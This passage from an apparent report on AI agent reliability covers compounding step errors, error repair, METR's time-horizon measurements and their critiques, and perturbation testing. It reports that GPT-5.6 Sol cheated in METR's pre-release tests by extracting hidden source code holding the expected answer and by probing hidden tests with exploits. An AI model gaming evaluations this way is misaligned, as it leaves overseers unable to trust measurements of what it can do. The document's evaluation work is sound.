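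*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of sales-tax decisions, describes tasks with five required parts. In such tasks, the share of cases that are entirely right can be higher or lower than the product of the parts' accuracies. It is higher when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when errors fall on different cases or arise as one agent passes work to another.

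Clustering can make a large difference. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents carry out workflows of dependent calls to software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments attempted separately, which would predict a 35% pass rate for 20-segment workflows if failures were independent. It passed 72.7%. An agent that could handle the early segments of a workflow could usually handle the later ones too. The pass rule was also more lenient for whole workflows, since the grader checked only the last segment and the earlier results that mattered for it. The study doesn't separate these two effects, so the whole gap can't be attributed to clustering.

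### Errors that the agent repairs

The formula s^n treats every error as fatal, but an agent may notice that it opened the wrong booking and go back. If it makes an error at a fraction e of steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors before they do any damage, the chance of getting past a step is

s = 1 − e × (1 − r)

With errors at 5% of steps and 90% of them repaired, only 0.5% of steps are fatal, and the agent completes a 100-step task 61% of the time. Without repair, it would complete the task 0.6% of the time. For the same 5% error rate, other repair rates give:

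| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 19% | 1.6% |
| 55% | 10% |
| 66% | 18% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 98% | 90% |

Measured repair rates are well below 90%, at least for older models. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Language models flagged errors, and researchers checked each one. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop software and 32.8% on websites. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%. The median desktop repair took two steps, but the longest took 78, which would exceed many step limits. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the much smaller Qwen3-8B later recovered from 18.74% of its faulty steps in two tests of tool use.

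Real runs are also less clear-cut than the formula. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired all their errors, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. Some unrepaired errors were therefore harmless, and some runs failed even though the agent had repaired every recorded error. Repairing only some errors would be expected to help little if a single remaining error is often enough to make a task fail. Easier tasks probably have both more repairs and more successes, so the 39-point difference between repairing all errors and repairing none doesn't measure the benefit of repair itself.

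An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This suggests that agents could have repaired more errors, though the sample can't provide a repair rate because it leaves out the runs that agents rescued. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the agent would have followed the same bad plan again. Going back also can't undo an outside action, such as an email to the wrong guest.

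Catching an error before the agent acts on it avoids that problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. Even with 99.9999% accuracy per move, an agent would have only a 35% chance of finishing without an error. For each move, the system collected answers from a language model until one had three votes, then used that answer. Voting works well here because every move has one correct answer, but as with a panel of graders, it can't correct a mistake that all the answers share.

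### Execution without planning

A failure late in a task could come from a bad plan, missing knowledge or a slip in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated these slips by giving the model both the knowledge and the plan. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan, so the model did not have to make one.

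All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models completed more turns without an error, although the task required no extra knowledge. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so errors accumulated faster than they would have at a constant error rate.

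To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, an effect of the longer text. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

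Self-conditioning can't reduce the chance of an error-free run, because it begins only after an error. It matters when errors aren't fatal, and it may limit the value of repair if a corrected mistake stays in the agent's history. It can also lead an evaluator who multiplies the average accuracy at each turn to underestimate the chance of an error-free run, because those averages include runs that have already gone wrong, where later errors are more likely.

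Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, didn't show the effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning, couldn't reliably add even six numbers at once. With at least 80% accuracy, reasoning models managed this many:

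| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025. Adding numbers is also much simpler than changing bookings, since it involves no choice of actions and has only one right route. Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

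Removing old turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning. But Mittal found that success fell faster as tasks got longer when agents saw a shortened history, which he attributes to the loss of their earlier reasoning. Evaluators should therefore test an agent with the memory settings it will have in use.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer a different explanation for failures on long repetitive tasks. They argue that small inaccuracies build up inside the model until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token, so an error may not come from any single bad step. Their formula, which has two adjustable numbers, closely matched the accuracy of three models from 2025 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions.

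### Longer tasks in three kinds of work

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured the decline on tasks closer to ordinary work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them equally among four groups by estimated human working time. They ran ten models with openly available weights three times per task in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. In the simpler scaffold, the success rates were:

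| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
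| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Average | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks but was 16 points behind MiniMax M2.5 on the longest, so testing only on short tasks would have been a poor way to choose between them.

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent takes. A 45-to-60-minute document task may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

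The figures in Khanal and colleagues' paper don't in general support their conclusion that success falls faster than multiplying the success rates of the steps would predict. They treat the 30–120 minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so they predict 0.758^4, or 33%, for the longer ones, and it scored 22.2%. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, scored 84.8% against a prediction of 74%. Measured in human time, the factor should be at least six, because the longer tasks take at least 30 minutes and the shortest take five minutes or less. With a factor of six, all ten models did better than predicted. Each group contains different tasks, so a mixture of easy and hard ones could explain this, as it could in METR's data.

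The sample also contains no closed models, and stronger models have since appeared. Khanal and colleagues estimated the human times and checked only some of these estimates against their own work. They also ended runs that reached a step limit or 120,000 input tokens, so some failures on long tasks may be due to these limits. Each group has 99 tasks, which leaves many of the success rates uncertain by seven to ten percentage points. The paper also gives a second set of success rates for the same runs, which differs from the first by up to five points.

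### Measuring steps inside whole runs

When every step has to be right, the success rate for the whole task always equals the product of the steps' success rates, if each step's rate is measured only on runs in which all the earlier steps were right. Suppose the hotel runs its agent on 1,000 booking changes. After the agent has found the reservation and the policy, 980 runs are still correct. After it has worked out the price, 931 are, and 912 are correct at the end. The rates for the three parts are 98%, 95% and 98%, and their product is 91.2%, which matches the 912 correct runs out of 1,000.

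Combining the separate rates is no better than counting the 912 successes, but the rates show that more runs fail at the price calculation than at any other step. Testing each step in isolation would miss the effects of earlier choices and a longer history. When agents can correct their mistakes, the evaluator should place checkpoints where an error becomes final, such as just before the agent charges a card. Otherwise, a mistake that the agent later corrects would count as a failure.

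Step accuracy is more useful for predicting success on a task nobody has run. If a family wants to move three bookings at once, the hotel might estimate the chance of success as 0.912^3, or 76%. This is reasonable if each booking needs the same work and an error in one doesn't affect the others. The estimate will be too low if the agent's failures cluster on a few unusual rates and the family's bookings all have the same rate, or if the agent notices a mistake in the first booking while working on the second. It will be too high if the longer request makes every booking harder, as the longer chains did in Zhao's experiment.

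A few dozen runs of the three-booking task would show whether the formula's prediction is much too high or too low, but they wouldn't justify using the formula for 20 bookings. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the formula predicted that agents would pass 84.3% of two-segment workflows, and they passed 84.4%. For 20-segment workflows, the prediction was off by 33 percentage points.

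## Success probability and task length: the time horizon

An evaluator can run an agent on whole tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to the results, instead of multiplying the accuracies of single steps. METR does this for leading AI models, measuring a task's length by the time a human expert would need. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. If an agent has a two-hour horizon at 50%, the curve predicts that it will succeed in half of its runs on tasks that take an expert two hours.

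### From tasks to a curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear criteria that a program can check. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the set has about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours. A third person who gives up after six hours doesn't affect the result. Where METR has no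 reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR then chooses a scaffold for the model on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent gets six independent runs at each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and tokens. Staff review the runs flagged for possible cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens. In theory the runs take about a day, but METR says the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and some tasks need repair.

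The last step is to fit the curve. If t is the length of a task in human time,

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal (h/t)^b. If b is 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds. With a two-hour horizon, the odds are then 2 to 1 on a one-hour task, 1 to 1 on a two-hour task and 1 to 2 on a four-hour task. If b is 0.5, each doubling divides the odds by only about 1.4.

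An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, so they aren't fully independent estimates (METR, 2026). The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model improves only on long tasks that earlier models usually failed, its curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at any task. METR thinks a more flexible curve would be better, but it kept the simple one partly to make the method easy to understand and partly because it had added the 80% horizon mostly as a check on the 50% one.

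### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, and is a poor guide to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a whole program at once. The task length must also be that of a single piece of work. For example, METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. The hotel's twenty booking changes are likewise twenty short tasks, and no time horizon gives the probability of getting all twenty right.

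An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. METR illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon at the time was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it somewhere between agent A and agent B in the hotel example. If it had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, its pass^2 for the whole group would be 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or 42%, compared with 25% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

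The same is true of METR's data in general. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed the data for 26 models and checked how often all of a model's runs on one task had the same result. This happened 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on task length. Length therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular agent. A company that wants to give an agent a particular two-hour job will learn more from running that job ten times than from the agent's time horizon.

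### Results from 2025 to November 2026

METR's first paper on the subject, published in March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the longest 50% horizon among leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced those estimates. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or agents could easily cheat. The new set had 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14.

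| Model | 2025 estimate (minutes) | January 2026 estimate (minutes) | 95% interval, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and chance variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new software for running the tests. Because estimates for older models fell and those for recent ones rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes, so the 131-day figure is less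 exact than it looks.

The next models were close to the limit of what these tasks could measure. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. In March, it corrected a mistake in its regularization (a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following chance variation too closely), and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. When an agent can do most of the longest tasks at least some of the time, there is little data on where its success rate drops below one half.

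In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed to build much longer ones.

Cheating caused a separate problem in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in ReAct, its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these runs. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, which is a reason for some caution,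 though the account is unflattering.

In November 2026, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper.

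The human times behind these newest horizons are less reliable, because most of those in the new set are estimates. Most of the times for the longest tasks were already estimates in January, when METR had timed people on only five of the 31. It's expensive to pay several experts for a week each, and some of them will fail the task.

The November update also includes work that requires judgment, and the models did worse on it. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below" it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people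 did. METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve at them, but the results do show that a horizon of a work week in software doesn't carry over to a week of research planning.

### Trying to calculate a 99% horizon

A hotel that wants 99% reliability could try to calculate a 99% horizon from the published 50% and 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR originally reported 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. METR has since corrected these figures, but the calculation would run into the same difficulty with the new ones.

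The two points fix the whole logistic curve. Going from 14.5 hours down to 63 minutes makes the task 13.8 times shorter and raises the odds of success from 1 to 4, so b = ln(4) / ln(13.8) = 0.53. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which gives

99% horizon = 14.5 hours / 99^(1/0.53) ≈ 9 seconds

With the half-life formula, which assumes a constant hazard rate, the same 50% horizon gives

99% horizon = 14.5 hours × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 13 minutes

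The second answer is nearly 90 times the first. At other lengths, the predicted success rates are:

| Task length | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 89.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 hour | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 8 hours | 58% | 68% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 40% | 24% |

For 15-minute tasks, the curves differ by only nine percentage points, but one predicts about 10 failures in 100 runs and the other about one. A company would need to check all of the agent's work at the higher failure rate, but almost none of it at the lower one.

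The half-life formula is less well supported here. It would put the 80% horizon at 4.7 hours, far from METR's 63 minutes, and Ord had already abandoned it because of METR's data. The 9-second figure may still be wrong, because a Weibull curve, the more flexible formula that Ord turned to, can match both of METR's published horizons exactly and gives a 99% horizon of about 3 seconds. Those two horizons don't favor either the Weibull curve or the curve that gives 9 seconds.

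No theory establishes which curve is right, either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning fails. On the puzzles, a logistic curve and exponential decay ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons. Curves that agree this well in the middle of the data can still give very different horizons at a 99% success rate.

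Small errors also grow on the way from 80% to 99%. For any logistic curve of this kind,

99% horizon = h × (80% horizon / h)^3.3

where 3.3 is ln(99) / ln(4). If Opus 4.6's true 80% horizon were 90 minutes instead of 63, its 99% horizon would be 28 seconds instead of 9. Given an interval for the 50% horizon that runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, an error of that size in the 80% horizon would be no surprise.

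METR gives several reasons for not reporting a direct measurement of 99% reliability. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. The result would also depend much more on methodological choices and on any broken tasks. Ruling out a 1% failure rate would take 299 runs without a failure, each on a different task of about the same length, but METR's January set had only 228 tasks of all lengths.

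METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at very similar rates. That seems plausible, though the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than separate measurements would be. Even if the hotel knew that the 99% horizon doubles every few months, it couldn't tell when that horizon will reach the length of a booking change without knowing whether it is now 9 seconds or 13 minutes.

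The hotel doesn't need to know the 99% horizon, because it is an average over all tasks of a given length, including those the agent always fails. GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of its two-hour tasks, although its 99% horizon would have been far shorter than two hours. If an agent always completes booking changes, a few hundred runs on real requests will show it.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

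METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from the same set of answers. In their version,

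success probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − cd))

where a is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the task and c is a constant shared by all models. Instead of assuming a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, they fitted a spline, a smooth curve that can bend where the data require it. They also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family resemble one another.

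The line was close to straight at most lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the spline wasn't following chance variation, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their predictions were more accurate than a straight-line model's on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same horizons for the strongest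 models.

The correction hardly changes the latest horizons, but it affects how to interpret the trend. METR measures the doubling time since 2023 starting from GPT-4, whose horizon was about 3.5 minutes. Later models had to cross the whole flat stretch, where extra human time added little difficulty, and this may account for some of the rapid growth in those years.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of models' general ability at software tasks than of the length of task they can do. This matters little for comparing two models, but judging whether an agent can do a 20-minute task requires more caution.

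They see no reason to expect the nearly straight line to continue beyond their longest tasks, which take up to 30 hours. It could flatten again or get steeper. The method also depends on a link between human time and difficulty that doesn't exist everywhere. METR found only a weak link for questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

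### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain, since METR often has only a few attempts per task, excludes failed attempts, and relies on estimates where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes this uncertainty in METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before allowing for other sources of error.

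These two results differ because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that this could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, which the public data can't rule out. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR reports.

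Leaving out failed human attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who failed would mostly have needed more time than those who finished. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's January data. All four fit the past about equally well but gave very different projections. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, a far larger error than is likely in the 50% horizons. In its March note, METR considered letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from what its human completion time would predict, as both re-analyses with item-response models do. METR was unsure of the effect but thought the results would probably stay within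 its existing confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian later found that the results for some GPT-4-era models fell outside those intervals.

### Objections to the time horizon

Critics most often object that METR's tasks are too clean. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that they are unrealistic and that people risk reading too much into even the 80% figures. METR largely agrees, describing its tasks as much cleaner than real work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score. It found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its reviews of AI-written code also support the criticism. METR therefore rejects the idea that an agent with an eight-hour horizon could automate an eight-hour job. The disagreement is mainly over how others use the chart. For example, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that horizons extrapolated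 from METR's results are 33 to 41 times as long as those measured on work inside OpenAI and Google.

A more technical problem is that METR had few long tasks. In 2025, when leading models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 of its tasks were in that range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the tasks' topics were public, so a company could lengthen its models' horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. With 14 tasks, learning to do one more raises the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. A reader agreed that individual horizons were noisy and easy to game, but replied that the exponential trend covered six years and had also appeared in other data. Both points seem right. One model's horizon is weak evidence that the model is better than its predecessor, but training on a few topics could not easily produce a trend across a dozen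 models. METR's added tasks reduced the problem somewhat. With the January set, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

The people METR times also lack context that most professionals have. They see each project for the first time, whereas an employee knows the code, remembers earlier conversations and can often go straight to the fault. METR says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert needs for the same work, and suggests treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. If an employee who knows the project needs only 30 minutes, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of saving that employee half an hour. The bias from failed attempts has the opposite effect, making tasks look too short, and METR's data don't show which bias is larger.

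The 50% threshold is also lower than most companies would accept, and METR's 80% horizons are much shorter, barely an hour in the first figures for Opus 4.6. But people fail at long tasks too, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human contractors. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

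A human comparison makes sense for a manager deciding who should do a job, but this version sets the horizon where the model's success curve crosses the human one. When the two curves have almost the same slope, a small change in either can move that point a long way. If the model's success falls no faster than a person's, the curves may never cross, and the horizon becomes infinite. The human success rate also depends on how long contractors were willing to keep trying, which may have more to do with pay than with ability. Reporting the horizon at several fixed success rates, as METR does at 50% and 80%, avoids these problems and lets each user pick the rate that suits the job.

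Cotra argued in March 2026 that long projects are usually easier to divide among several people than short tasks. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a company can usually break up a month-long project, and always breaks up work that takes years. If most long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, an agent that could dependably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring very long tasks by the time a whole team would need.

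Dividing the work doesn't remove the need for reliability, though. A six-month project is about thirteen 80-hour pieces. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each piece would get all thirteen right only 5.5% of the time if its failures were independent. A person or another agent would therefore have to find the failed pieces and have them redone.

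## Testing under changed conditions

Evaluators test an agent under changed conditions by deliberately altering a task's wording, tools or data, without changing the correct outcome, and measuring how far the success rate falls. Researchers call such an alteration a perturbation. If the task is to change a guest's booking, evaluators might reword the request or make the booking system time out halfway through. Repeated runs of the original task don't show how the agent would handle either situation. A random sample of real requests covers the usual variety of wording, but not future software updates.

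### Changing a task without changing the right outcome

*ReliabilityBench* treats two versions of a task as equivalent if they should lead to the same end state, whatever steps the agent takes. A guest whose stay begins on 5 June can write "move it to 12 June" or "push it back a week", and either way the reservation should begin on 12 June.

Rewording a task can easily change its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword tasks in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. In one published example, a traveler's three checked bags become "a few bags", three in total. This omits the word "checked", which may affect the baggage charge. The example comes from a more heavily reworded set than the one used for their main results. However, the only filter they describe removes leftover formatting and very short texts, so some of the failures they attribute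 to rewording may come from faulty rewordings.

Software can change data formats more safely. In the same study, a departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM and "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber". The software translates the agent's calls back to the original format before they reach the database, so the task remains solvable.

Random tool faults can make a comparison between agents unfair, since one may get an error on a payment and another on a harmless lookup. *When Tools Fail* (2026) avoids this by specifying in advance which tool will fail and what it will return.

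Evaluators also need to check the altered tasks. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) had a separate language model confirm that only one thing had changed, that the goal was the same, and that the task could still be completed. When they removed a necessary detail, the agent could still succeed by asking a simulated user for it. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted misleading messages and other hazards in a set of simulated apps. To check that no planted record had completed a task by accident, they confirmed that an agent that did nothing would fail all 3,678 versions.

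Even with sound perturbations, a single comparison can mislead because results vary from run to run. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault per run into 24 multi-step tasks and checked whether the agent reached the same end state as in a clean run. Two clean runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time. Timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values made no clear difference to agreement, and only removing a tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. An evaluator who assumed that clean runs always agree would have attributed much ordinary variation to the faults.

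### The Princeton reliability profile

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton built the most detailed profile of this kind and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two sets of tasks. The first was 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling or programming and have short, exact answers. The second was the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had no known faults.

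Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The tests also included five rewordings of each task, changed data formats, and faults injected into 20% of tool calls. After each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for rule violations.

Consistency concerns the repeated runs. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed,

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

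A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if only three do. The preprint's formula mistakenly gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so the consistency figures from early 2026 are out of date. The profile also measures how similar the agent's actions and their order are across runs, and how much its costs vary.

Robustness compares success rates:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions / success rate under original conditions

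with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this separately for rewordings, formats and faults.

Predictability depends on the agent's stated confidence. If c is that confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

The average of (c − y)² is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks. Its predictability is 0.79 if it always states 70% confidence, and 0.97 if it states 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails.

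Two further measures separate the abilities that the Brier score combines. Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues score calibration by grouping results by confidence, averaging the gaps between confidence and success rate, and subtracting that average from 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton's *Methodology* counts ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The agent that always says 70% also scores 0.5, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

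For violations such as unauthorized changes or wrong charges, the formula is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averages can hide rare disasters. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

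### Findings by dimension

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes combined scores for the 15 agents. For the main measures, the ranges and averages are:

| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
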